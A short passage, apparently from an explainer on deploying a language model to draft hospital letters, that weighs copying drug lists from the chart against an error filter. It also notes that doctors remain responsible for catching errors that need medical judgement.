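An even simpler safeguard would be to copy the list of drugs from the chart, so that the model never writes it. That would leave the 25 other errors, of which doctors would miss 10 at the same checking rate. Copying the list would also keep working when the model changed. A filter tuned to the old model's typical mistakes might miss those of the new one, so staff should include the filter when they rerun the test set.

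Neither safeguard helps with errors that take medical judgement to spot, such as understating a worrying scan result in a letter. For these, the hospital still depends on doctors to read the draft critically, and those doctors need to know which parts no program has checked.
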